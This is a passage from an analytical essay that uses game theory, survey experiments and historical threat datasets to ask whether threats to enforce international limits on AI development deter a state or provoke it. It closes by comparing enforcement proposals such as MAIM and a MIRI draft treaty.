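| Others can easily destroy B's clusters | B fears a sudden loss and has a reason to hide or hurry | Spiral, unless the regime can act before B responds |
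| B can cheaply protect its declared clusters | B is less afraid, but threats of sabotage carry less weight | Away from both models; sanctions matter more |
| Inspectors can recognise forbidden work | B expects the regime to catch cheating and to spare compliance | Deterrence |
| Inspection exposes military or commercial secrets | B cannot safely prove that it has complied | Spiral |
| The first to succeed gains a lasting advantage | B risks too much by stopping and doubts promises of restraint | Spiral |
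| B would remain safe if a rival got ahead | B can afford to stop and wait | Deterrence, if the regime can still hurt B |
| The regime finds the cluster early and has agreed on its response | B cannot expect to finish first | Deterrence |
| B can finish or move the work before the regime acts | B has a reason to speed up after a threat | Spiral |
| Nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI | B may assume that a rival is about to succeed | Spiral, though doubt may also discourage gambles |

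## How a threat imposes a cost and reveals intentions

An enforcement threat increases the penalty State B expects for a violation. The threat is also evidence about the governments behind it, because hostile governments threaten more readily than friendly ones. The deterrence model focuses on the penalty, and the spiral model on the evidence. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can put both into one calculation. The deterrence threshold could not do this because it omitted how the threat changes B's opinion of the regime.

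### The compliance game

Suppose that B and the other members each choose whether to comply with the limits or secretly violate them. B values the four possible results as follows:

| | Others comply | Others violate |
|---|---|---|
| **B complies** | 4 | 0 |
| **B violates** | 3 | 2 |

These are the payoffs of a state that acts from fear. It likes mutual restraint best, so it would gain nothing by cheating while other members comply. Its worst outcome is to be the only one complying.

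Let p be B's trust, meaning the probability it gives to the others complying, and let s be the penalty it expects for violating. Complying is worth 4p on average. Violating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) − s, which comes to 2 + p − s. B therefore complies when

p ≥ (2 − s)/3

B needs a trust level of 0.67 without a threat, but only 0.47 when the expected penalty is 0.6. If B's trust stayed the same, the threat could only help.

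But the threat may also lower B's trust. A penalty of 0.6 lowers the threshold by 0.2, so the threat moves B closer to complying only if its trust falls by less than 0.2. A state with a trust of 0.55 violates without a threat, but complies if the threat lowers its trust to 0.50, as the deterrence model predicts. A state with a trust of 0.70 complies without a threat, but begins to violate if the same threat lowers its trust to 0.40, as the spiral model predicts.

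The regime wrongly suspected the state that began at 0.70, which had no secret cluster when the regime threatened it. The threat caused the violation it was meant to prevent.

If B is a greedy state, for which violating alone is worth 5 instead of 3, it complies only when p is at least 2 − s. Trust can't exceed 1, so reassurance alone never works on this state, and the expected penalty must be at least 1. An expected penalty of 1.5 lowers the threshold to 0.5, and with a penalty of 2, either kind of state complies whatever it believes about the others. A regime that could impose such a heavy penalty with near certainty would not need to worry about frightening B, as long as B still expected the regime to spare it if it complied.

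An ultimatum can also provoke a state into violating without making it more afraid. Suppose that B's leaders would lose 0.5 at home by giving in to a public ultimatum. Complying is then worth 4p − 0.5, and with the penalty of 0.6 the threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.63. The state at 0.50 would therefore violate again.

### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman describe a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", the same kind of game as B's. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other defects. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by defecting whatever the other does.

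The payoffs in their table match the written description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each entry. Both states get 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The entry is "2,0" when only the row player cooperates and "0,2" when only the column player does. Under the usual convention, which puts the row player's payoff first, a state would do better by cooperating whatever the other did, since 10 beats 0 and 2 beats 1, and there would be no dilemma. With the column player's payoff first, a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 2. If p is a state's trust, meaning the probability it gives to the other cooperating, then cooperating is worth 10p and defecting is worth 1 + p, so the state cooperates if p is at least 1/9, or about 0.11.

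With a threshold that low, Katzke and Futerman argue, inspection could be "far from perfect" and the treaty would probably not need strong enforcement, because no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust in the others. Threatening a state that already had this trust could only reduce it.

The low threshold depends on the payoff for cooperating alone being only 1 below the payoff for a race. But Katzke and Futerman assume that a rival's superintelligence would leave a state at the rival's mercy, which they count as a worst case. If cooperating alone were worth −100 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would be 101/109, or about 0.93. They could reply that a race is nearly as bad, since it could end in war or in a system nobody controls. A lower payoff for the race would bring the threshold down again.

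Their own worked example, however, points to a high threshold. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, which means its trust that China would not build must be above 0.9. With a threshold that high, even a small loss of trust could restart the race.

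Their analysis also covers only states that put security first, so it does not show that a greedy state would cooperate. They distinguish verification, which raises each side's confidence without changing the payoffs, from a commitment device, which changes the payoffs. An enforcement threat also changes the payoffs, but it can lower confidence.

### What B learns from a threat

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The evidence counts for more if it is likely when the belief is true and unlikely when the belief is false.

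Suppose B starts with a 0.3 probability that the threatener is hostile, meaning that it wants to cripple B and would do so whether or not B kept to the limits. A hostile government would issue the threat with probability 0.9. If a benign government would issue it with probability t, the probability of hostility after a threat is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × t)

To apply this to the compliance game, suppose B expects benign members to obey the limits and hostile ones to cheat. B's trust is then 1 minus the probability of hostility, so it starts at 0.70. With an expected penalty of 0.6, B complies only if its trust is at least 0.47.

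| Would a benign government threaten? | Probability of hostility after the threat | B's trust | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Complies |
| With probability 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | Violates |
| Always, because a rule obliges every government to | 0.30 | 0.70 | Complies |

The ultimatum could be worded identically in all three rows. B's response depends on what B thinks a well-meaning government would have done. The regime would have to more than double the expected penalty, to about 1.4, to make B comply in the middle row.

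If B has an undeclared cluster, it knows that any responsible government would object, so t is fairly high and B learns little about the regime's intentions from the threat. An innocent B can think of fewer good reasons for the threat, so it may put t at 0.1 and decide that the regime is inventing a violation. False accusations are therefore more alarming than accurate ones, and a regime with poor detection will make more of them.

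The two sides may also disagree about t. Jervis found that threateners often think their good intentions are obvious, so they in effect assume that t is high. If B puts t at 0.1, its reaction will surprise them.

### Threats fixed in advance

The bottom row of the table supports writing threats into the agreement. If the rules require an ultimatum whenever a member's undeclared chips exceed a certain number, a hostile regime and a benign one both have to issue it, so B learns nothing about the regime's motives from the ultimatum.

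A rule requiring the threat could make a difference even to a state that is already violating. If B thinks the regime is hostile with probability 0.45, its trust is 0.55. Suppose the regime chooses to threaten B, and B thinks a benign regime would have done so with probability 0.5. B's trust then falls to 0.40 and it keeps violating. If a rule required the threat, B's trust would stay at 0.55 and the same penalty would be enough to make it comply.

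For this to work, the regime must have little discretion. If its leading members decide whom to inspect or when the evidence is good enough, B can infer their intentions from those decisions. B would also look at whether the regime had ever sent the same ultimatum to one of its strongest members. A technical body outside the control of B's rivals could decide whether a member had crossed the line, though the members would still have to carry out the penalty.

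Fixed threats have two disadvantages for a benign regime. It would have to issue a formal ultimatum in cases where a quiet conversation might have been enough, and it would lose the chance to reassure B by holding back. In the example where a benign government threatens half the time, B's estimate of the probability that the government is hostile falls from 0.3 to 0.08 if no threat comes. If a rule decided when to threaten, B would learn from the absence of a threat only that nothing had triggered the rule.

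A more serious objection is that B may think the rules themselves are hostile. A cap just above the size of the leaders' existing systems would keep B behind them permanently, so a government that wanted B to stay behind would be keen to propose one. If hostile drafters would propose such a cap with probability 0.9 and benign ones with probability 0.6, reading the draft raises B's estimate that the drafters are hostile from 0.3 to 0.39 and lowers its trust in them to 0.61. The later ultimatum doesn't change either number.

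Supporters of fixed rules can answer that B has at least learned this before building anything, while it can still ask for a different cap or refuse to join. That answer is much weaker for a state that joined under pressure, and it doesn't apply to a state that never joined.

### Suspicion without bias

Spirals don't require psychological error, though the spiral model's supporters have often blamed them on it. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997) proves that a build-up can make a perfectly rational rival more afraid.

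In Kydd's model, a state is either greedy or security-seeking, and either trusting or fearful. Neither state knows the other's motives or what motives the other attributes to it. Each collects some intelligence, which may be wrong, and then decides whether to arm. In the equilibrium that produces a spiral (a set of strategies that no state can improve on by changing only its own), trusting security-seekers do not arm, while fearful ones do. An observer who sees a state arming can therefore conclude that it is not a trusting security-seeker.

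Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a state has a 30 percent chance of being greedy, a 35 percent chance of being security-seeking and fearful, and a 35 percent chance of being security-seeking and trusting. If only the first two kinds of state arm, then seeing the state arm raises the probability that it is greedy from 30 percent to 0.30/0.65, or about 46 percent. The observer is right to become more suspicious, even after allowing for the possibility that the state is only frightened.

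This weakens the idea that leaders could avoid spirals by understanding each other's fears. Understanding would keep them from exaggerating what a build-up means, but some suspicion would remain. Restraint is more promising in Kydd's model. A trusting state reveals its motives by not arming, so tension can also spiral downwards.

Rational suspicion also has a limit. In the earlier example, B expects a threat with probability 0.62. A threat raises its estimate of hostility from 0.30 to 0.44, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.08. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two new estimates average 0.30. If B became more suspicious after threats but no less suspicious when none came, the cause would probably be bias, since Bayes' rule could not explain it.

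Kydd also finds that security-seeking states are especially likely to show restraint if they are weak or if arms races and wars are expensive for them. A regime led by the strongest AI powers is not an obvious candidate for such restraint, but it could still send a costly signal, such as letting B's inspectors into its members' data centres.

A signal reveals a government's intentions only if it costs little enough for a benign government to send and too much for a hostile one to copy. Suppose that gaining B's trust is worth 2 to any government. Opening its data centres costs a benign government 1, in lost secrecy, and a hostile one 3, because inspectors would find its secret project. Only the benign government opens them, so B can tell the two apart. If the inspectors saw only a few rooms and the visit cost either government 1, the hostile one would agree too and B would learn nothing. If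 the visit cost even a benign government 3, neither would agree. Kydd makes the same point about military concessions, arguing that an aggressor will willingly copy one that has no military value.

### When fear restrains

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, use a single formula for situations in which fear makes a state more aggressive and situations in which fear makes it back down. Each side chooses a hawkish or a dovish action. A hawkish action costs c. A side gains μ from being hawkish against a dove and loses d from being dovish against a hawk. If the other side is hawkish with probability h, the net gain from being hawkish is

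μ − c + (d − μ)h

When d is larger than μ, a side is more inclined to be hawkish the more it expects the other to be. Suppose c = 4, μ = 2 and d = 6. The net gain is −1 when h is 0.25 and +1 when h is 0.75, so greater fear of the other side makes a dove switch to being a hawk. With μ = 6 and d = 2, the signs reverse and the switch is from hawk to dove. Economists call the actions "strategic complements" in the first case and "strategic substitutes" in the second. Baliga and Sjöström treat the two cases as simplified versions of the fear that preceded the First World War and the lack of deterrence that emboldened Hitler before the Second.

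B's compliance game can produce both patterns. The table shows how large the expected penalty must be for B to comply, given three different payoffs from violating alone.

| Value to B of violating alone | Penalty needed at a trust of 0.70 | Penalty needed at a trust of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

When violating alone is worth 3 or 5, a threat that frightens B makes it harder to deter. When violating alone is worth 7, B mostly wants to exploit members that comply, so it is less tempted if it suspects that they are cheating too. Frightening B then helps the threatener slightly, and reassuring B makes it more likely to violate. But greed alone doesn't guarantee that frightening B is safe, because the greedy state in the middle row still becomes harder to deter as its trust falls.

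Baliga and Sjöström prove results about an extremist, a third party who sends a public message before the two sides choose their actions. Everyone knows what the extremist wants, but the extremist knows more than the opponent does about the leader of one country. When fear makes both sides more aggressive, a hawkish extremist can raise the risk of conflict and make both sides worse off, while a dovish one has no influence. When fear makes a side back down, a hawkish extremist has no influence. A dovish one can persuade its own country to yield, but this makes the opponent more hawkish.

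The theorems therefore apply when someone other than the regime, such as a hard-line minister in a member state or a company that would profit from a confrontation, announces that the regime is about to attack B's data centres. They don't cover an ultimatum from the regime itself. In the model, the hawkish extremist provokes only when the leader is undecided, because a committed hawk would be aggressive anyway and a committed dove would ignore the provocation. B could take such an announcement as mild evidence that the government was still undecided.

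B and the regime would find it hard to agree to ignore the provocation. Each side wants the other to be dovish whether or not it plans to be dovish itself, so an appeal for calm reveals very little about the plans of the side making it. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak at home.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that fear makes both sides more aggressive when conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. A cyberattack on a training run could meet both conditions. In Kydd's model, too, two security-seeking states are in danger of war only if striking first brings an advantage. Sanctions give much less of an advantage to whoever moves first, which is a reason to prefer them against a frightened state.

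### Assurance

All these calculations assume that B avoids the penalty by complying. If B expects a penalty of r even when it complies, only the difference between the two penalties restrains it, and the threshold in the compliance game becomes (2 − s + r)/3. With s at 0.6 and r at 0.3, B needs a trust of 0.57 instead of 0.47. If r equals s, the threshold returns to 0.67 and the threat does nothing to restrain B, though it may still reduce B's trust.

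Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* separates this kind of promise from ordinary reassurance, in which a state tries to persuade another that it means no harm. A state making a threat can't say that, because it does intend harm if the target refuses. B may still think the regime is hostile and comply anyway, as long as it believes the punishment depends on its own actions.

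Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, find that threats are useful in a wide range of disputes because they can win a better deal among the outcomes that both sides prefer to war. Assurances are necessary only when war would otherwise follow, either because the sides place too little value on compromises or because power is shifting between them. Both conditions could apply to B, since half a training run may be worth almost nothing to it and closing the cluster would shift power towards its rivals. They also discuss false assurances in settings that include the Sudetenland crisis of September 1938, when Hitler called the territory his last demand in Europe.

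A stronger threat can weaken the assurance that B will not be punished if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a powerful state can threaten more believably but can also more easily make further demands. Suppose the regime places sabotage tools inside B's networks, doubling the penalty B expects for not complying from 0.6 to 1.2. If this also raises the penalty B expects after complying from 0.1 to 0.8, the difference between the two penalties falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the heavier threat restrains B less.

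Cebul and colleagues think a powerful state can make up for this with a reputation for restraint, built by keeping past bargains and not making further demands. Iraq saw no such restraint in the 1990s. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told United Nations weapons inspectors that, whether or not Iraq cooperated, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Libya gave up its nuclear programme after 2003 with American assurances against regime change, but in 2011 the United States intervened against its government. A new AI regime would have no reputation of its own, so B would probably judge it by the records of its leading members.

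Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the conflict between strong threats and believable promises. He studied it in the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and gives several reasons why a state may be punished even after it concedes. The state often faces several demands at once, so conceding one leaves the others in place. It may also face several threateners, any of which could punish it without the others. A concession can also reveal something that leads to new threats.

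State B could face all of these problems. After B closed the cluster, the regime's members might keep their sanctions in place because of a trade dispute. Pauly recommends attaching each punishment to a single demand, so that even a partial concession brings some relief. One member might also sabotage B's data centres after the regime had promised not to. Pauly advises a threatener to show that it controls such spoilers, but that would be difficult for a regime of sovereign states with their own cyber forces.

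The last problem arises if the regime knows of 12,000 undeclared chips but B has 20,000. A full confession would expose a larger violation than the one in the ultimatum. Pauly suggests that threateners tell the target what they already know, so that it can concede without revealing anything new. This would help B with the 12,000 chips, but B would also need an amnesty for the other 8,000. The regime would have to weigh the benefit of telling B what it knows against the risk of exposing how it found the chips.

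Pauly adds that an assurance doesn't have to be perfect, because a target will accept some risk of undeserved punishment to avoid a worse one. In the compliance game, if B's trust is 0.50 and its expected penalty is 0.6, B still complies when r is 0.1 or less.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba and prepared for air strikes and an invasion to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. He also publicly assured the Soviets that the United States would not invade Cuba if they removed the weapons under inspection. His brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months, provided that Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba on 28 October.

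It is unclear from the Cuban missile crisis whether the threat or the promises mattered more, since Khrushchev received both. For years, many accounts credited Kennedy's firmness alone, partly because his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey was secret. The secrecy kept Kennedy from looking as if he had traded away an ally's missiles under pressure, but it also meant that other governments drew lessons from the crisis without knowing the full settlement.

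The assurance was easier to believe than one to State B would be, partly because an American invasion would have been impossible to hide, whereas a regime could sabotage a data centre and deny it. The Soviet Union also kept its nuclear forces, so it could have punished a broken promise severely. Cebul and colleagues note that a promise of restraint between the nuclear superpowers seemed believable even when unstated.

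Cuban leader Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors onto the island, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships, where Americans could count them from aircraft and warships. B could similarly ship its chips out in view of cameras without opening its other sites. But B might have kept a copy of the system it had trained on them, so the regime would have a reason to keep searching, and perhaps threatening, after the last chip had left.

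## What experiments and statistics show about threats

Researchers have measured the effects of threats in survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of an invented crisis. This method can isolate a cause, but most of the participants have been ordinary citizens. Researchers have also counted the threats that states have made. These counts cover real governments, but only in disputes that led to a threat. The disputes concern airspace, territory and trade rather than AI, so applying the results to State B takes some guesswork.

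### Provocation in a survey experiment

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether harm from an opponent makes people more willing to fight. One of their pilot studies took place in China, but the 1,761 people in the main experiment were Americans, whom they recruited in February 2016 through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk. Everyone read about a tense dispute over American military flights in the East China Sea. One group read nothing more. The other four groups each read about one further event:

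- China shot down an American plane and its pilot died.
- A Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes and hit an American plane, whose pilot died.
- The same close passes ended in a near miss.
- An American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm.

The attack made respondents more willing to stand firm on every measure:

| Share of respondents who would | No incident | Chinese attack |
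|---|---|---|
| Use military force to assert the American claim | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some American military deaths | 27% | 38% |

People who read about the attack expected more American deaths to follow but were more willing to accept them, the opposite of what a simple deterrence model predicts. The attack's effect was six to ten times as large as the effect of whether the scenario described American forces in the area as superior or inferior.

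Supporters of the spiral model could say that the attack revealed how dangerous China was, and respondents did become more likely to think that China planned to expand its military presence. Dafoe and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the collision with the near miss. The Chinese pilot flew the same way in both, and whether anyone died depended on luck. The two groups did not detectably differ in their views of China's plans and military strength, but 58 percent supported force after the collision, compared with 46 percent after the near miss. The storm death had no effect, so a death raised resolve only when an opponent had caused it.

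The collision result suggests that provocation, rather than fear, raised people's resolve, because their beliefs about what China wanted did not visibly change. But the question about intentions covered only China's plans in the East China Sea, and Dafoe and colleagues concede that people might infer a more reckless opponent from a collision than from a near miss.

Their evidence on why people reacted this way is suggestive. Both the attack and the collision made people give more weight to punishing China and less to the cost of war, although avoiding war still mattered most overall. There was some sign that people thought the attack put American reputation at stake, but little sign that they thought the collision did. Dafoe and colleagues treat reputation and honour as one explanation and doubt that researchers can separate them yet. The difference would matter to an enforcement regime.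 Leaders who cared only about their reputation could accept a secret settlement, because nobody would see them yield, while leaders who felt humiliated might reject even that.

Of these events, the near miss is the most like a bare threat, because neither kills anyone. Support for force was 6 points higher after the near miss than with no incident, but with about 350 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deadly enforcement provokes people, but only weak evidence that the threat of it does.

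For threats alone, Dafoe and colleagues rely on historical cases such as the XYZ Affair of 1797–98, when French agents infuriated the American public by demanding bribes from American diplomats. From such cases they conclude that an act provokes more if it is public, explicit, intentional, disrespectful or deadly, and if nobody apologises for it. A formal ultimatum to B would be explicit and intentional almost by definition, but the regime could choose whether to make it public. If sabotage killed a technician at B's data centre, an apology and compensation might limit the reaction. Dafoe and colleagues credit apologies with reducing tension after several incidents, including the 2001 collision of an American and a Chinese plane near Hainan.

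### Public pressure on a government that wants to yield

*Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examines public pressure in China using two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, in which real events rather than researchers divide people into groups. The paper argues that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then do not take tough action, even if the provocation is remembered or exaggerated.

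If that holds for B, its leaders partly control how much yielding would hurt them. They could keep a private ultimatum secret if they meant to comply, or denounce it publicly if they wanted a reason to refuse. If the ultimatum is already public, they can choose only how angrily to respond.

A government can also present a retreat as a success. Researchers tested this tactic during a trade war between the United States and China, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. Some ways of claiming a win reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government for backing down. But when the United States claimed a win in the same terms, its claim could undermine the Chinese government's, even if the United States was the one backing down.

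The trade war is the closest of these cases to sanctions on chips. B might close its cluster and announce that the research was complete, but this would be harder if the regime declared victory. The regime would also want other members to know that its threat had worked, so keeping quiet for B's sake could weaken its warning to them.

Cebul and colleagues tested their argument about power and assurance on Americans, using another hypothetical dispute with China. They asked respondents whether China would still contest the American military presence after the United States had accepted its demand. Respondents were less confident that a concession would settle the dispute when China was more powerful, and more confident when it had a reputation for restraint. This supports Cebul and colleagues' advice that strong states should build a record of restraint.

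### Taking the other side's view

Many scholars expect conflict to ease when people see a dispute as their opponent sees it. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that this idea influenced the foreign policy of the last two Democratic US administrations. The idea also follows from Butterfield's view that leaders cannot imagine how frightening they look.

For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran a survey experiment in China and the United States. They found signs of the thinking that drives the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them towards escalation rather than cooperation.

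This is probably because people imagine the opponent as they already believe it to be. If the regime's officials think B is greedy, picturing B's plans in detail may only alarm them further. Their alarm would not always be a mistake, since B might really be greedy. The experiment measured what people wanted to do, not whether they had understood the other side correctly. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph on American and Chinese patterns of judgement, also warns of risks in using empathy to correct misperception.

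The threatening side's state of mind also matters. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, argue that people favour retaliation and the deterrence model when they rely on intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence comes from an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, writings by American Cold War officials and a case study of President Ronald Reagan. They think the instinct evolved because standing firm often worked, so their result does not discredit deterrence. But if a regime had only weeks to stop a training run, its officials might assume without checking that B should be threatened.

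Feeling powerful can have a similar effect. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that it makes people see more threat. The evidence includes experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and a text analysis of American Cold War officials. A regime led by the strongest AI powers might therefore overestimate the danger from B partly because its members felt strong.

### From citizens to officials

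These surveys asked citizens, who do not decide how B answers an ultimatum. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which political elites and ordinary people had received the same treatment, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. The public's answers are therefore a better guide to how officials would respond than critics assume, although an official still risks nothing by answering a survey.

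Deciding in a group does not seem to correct individual errors either. In three experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues (2022) found that groups were about as prone as individuals to several biases that make people more hawkish. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by a related team, found that groups started with a higher estimate of an opponent's resolve than individuals did but revised it less when they received new information. B's cabinet might take the regime's first warning seriously and then pay too little attention to later signals.

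Leaders can also misjudge their own public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer et al., 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. The surveys were not about provocation, but they suggest that B's leaders might refuse an ultimatum out of fear of public anger that they overestimate.

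### Military threats from 1918 to 2001

The main source on threats between real governments is the dataset described in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011). It contains 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened military force if the other refused. Demands to admit weapons inspectors qualify, but threats of sanctions alone do not. The cases therefore resemble a threat to bomb B's cluster more than a threat to stop selling B chips.

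| Threats in the dataset | Cases | Target complied fully |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Threatener had nuclear weapons and target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Threatener had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener mobilised or staged manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
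| Threatener did neither | 48 | 12.5% |

Sechser compares the overall success rate for compellent threats with two studies of deterrent threats, in which 59 percent and 50 percent succeeded. He concludes only tentatively that compellence is harder, because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. He also counts a threat as successful only if the target complies fully, so if B declared half its hidden chips, he would count that as partial compliance and not as a success.

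The 41.4 percent rate does not favour either model, because the dataset records whether a target gave in, but not whether it was greedy or frightened, or whether it armed faster afterwards.

The failures of strong threateners are harder for a simple deterrence model to explain, since a stronger state can impose a heavier punishment. Sechser tries to explain them in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). He argues that a threatener's power gives the target more reason to protect its reputation by standing firm. A powerful state can easily return with another demand, so the target may resist now to discourage that.

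Suppose that a target state, B, loses 10 if it yields to a threat and 15 if it resists. B yields if it expects only one demand. But suppose B thinks that yielding brings a 0.6 chance of a second demand, with the same loss, and that resisting would prevent it. B's expected loss from yielding is then 16, so it resists. If the threatener is weaker and the chance of a second demand is only 0.2, the expected loss from yielding is 12 and B yields. The stronger threatener could still make B yield by raising the loss from resisting to 20. Power therefore helps a threatener when it adds more to the punishment for resisting than to the target's expected loss from further demands.

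This differs from provocation because B need not be angry. It also differs from the spiral model, since a greedy B would make the same calculation. An AI regime could reduce the problem by limiting itself to one demand, but its rules would have to make a second demand difficult.

Findings on nuclear threats are more disputed. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on more than 200 compellent threats, finds that nuclear states succeed no more often than others, even with nuclear superiority. It argues that nuclear punishment would do the threatener too much harm to be believable when the threatener's survival is not at stake. Downes and Glaser put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent, but argue that a nuclear advantage can help if the two sides did not take it into account before the crisis. Sechser also cites a study in which nuclear-superior states usually did better in crises. These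 results are little guide to threats to sabotage a data centre, because that punishment would be more proportionate and so easier to believe.

The association between shows of force and success seems to support deterrence, but it may exist because governments mobilise when they are already serious. If so, a government that mobilised only to look serious might gain less. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a dissertation based on more than 124,000 archival documents, catalogues American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970. Its results cast doubt on standard theories about costly signals, including mobilisations, and on theories about reputation and assurances.

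The benefit of a show of force is also consistent with the experiment on provocation, because Sechser records mobilisations and manoeuvres separately from violence. For an AI regime, the equivalent would be to demonstrate a sabotage tool on its own equipment rather than damage B's cluster as a warning. However, the demonstration might make the tool useless, since B could learn how to block it.

### Threats that states never have to make

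Any record of ultimatums leaves out the states that were deterred before anyone needed to send them one. Suppose 100 states each want a secret cluster. A strict regime's published penalties stop 80 of them from starting, and 5 of the other 20 yield to an ultimatum. A dataset of ultimatums would show a success rate of 25 percent, although the regime had restrained 85 states. A lax regime's penalties stop only 40, and 30 of the other 60 yield to an ultimatum. Its success rate would be 50 percent, although it had restrained only 70 states.

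These numbers illustrate Fearon's argument about selection, which could explain part of the poor record of strong threateners. States may give a strong neighbour what it wants before it asks, so that it threatens only the most stubborn. Weak states made only 47 of the threats in Sechser's comparison of military spending, perhaps because they made threats only when they cared intensely or were asking for little. Sechser's comparisons do not adjust for such differences, and he presents them as a first check rather than a full test.

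Secrecy can hide successful threats too. More than 90 percent of the cases have a public news source from the time. If a government privately threatened another and the target complied at once, the news might never have reported it. Private threats could therefore succeed more often than the rate in the dataset, which matters for a regime deciding whether to approach B quietly.

Sechser argues that compellence is nevertheless easier to study than deterrence. A state that does nothing after a warning may never have planned to act, but a state that gives something up after a demand probably did so because of the threat. This difference helps researchers explain particular successes, but it does not recover the missing cases. Experiments avoid the selection problem by assigning threats at random, but their participants have no computing cluster to lose.

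Nuclear non-proliferation is a closer analogy to an AI agreement than most disputes in the dataset, because it involves inspectors, hidden facilities and technology with civilian uses. Some targets, such as Iraq and Libya, had also promised not to build the weapons. But an enrichment plant is easier to tell from ordinary industry than a forbidden training run is from a permitted one, and outsiders usually have years to respond to a bomb programme. Destroying an enrichment plant also sets a state back more than destroying a cluster would if B had already copied the system it trained there. There are few nuclear cases, and the threatening states often had other quarrels with the target, so we cannot use these cases to reliably estimate how often threats against B would succeed.

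## Which model AI enforcement proposals assume

Anyone who proposes a way to enforce limits on AI has to guess why a state would break them. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rival powers threaten to sabotage one another's attempts to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a complete treaty for MIRI, with force as a last resort, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Katzke and Futerman think states that understand the danger would hardly need enforcement.

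| Proposal | Why a state would build superintelligence | What would stop it | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | To dominate its rivals | The threat of sabotage | Deterrence |
| MIRI draft treaty | It expects to benefit, or suspects others of cheating | Inspection, then sanctions, then force | Deterrence for punishment, spiral for inspection |
| Katzke and Futerman | It thinks a rival is building it | Trust, with inspection to support it | Spiral |

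### What MAIM threatens

Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence disables the project before it succeeds. The state starts with mild interference and escalates step by step to heavier measures, which it has described in advance. The trigger Hendrycks and Khoja stress most is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They think it could turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance, or end with nobody in control. They also think sabotage is feasible, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, most AI companies have weak security and the supply of chips is easy to interrupt.

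Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a saboteur acts first and only has to make the project fail. B's punishment is therefore mostly losing the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that this may not deter anyone, since a state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses it too.

The deterrence threshold shows how serious the objection is. Suppose B would gain 10 from superintelligence but would waste 2 on the project if a rival sabotaged it. Sabotage would leave B 2 worse off than complying, so B complies only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 10/12, or 0.83. If B would also lose 10 by stopping because a rival would pull ahead, it suffers that loss whether it complies or is sabotaged. The threshold then rises to 20/22, or 0.91, and few governments could make sabotage look that likely.

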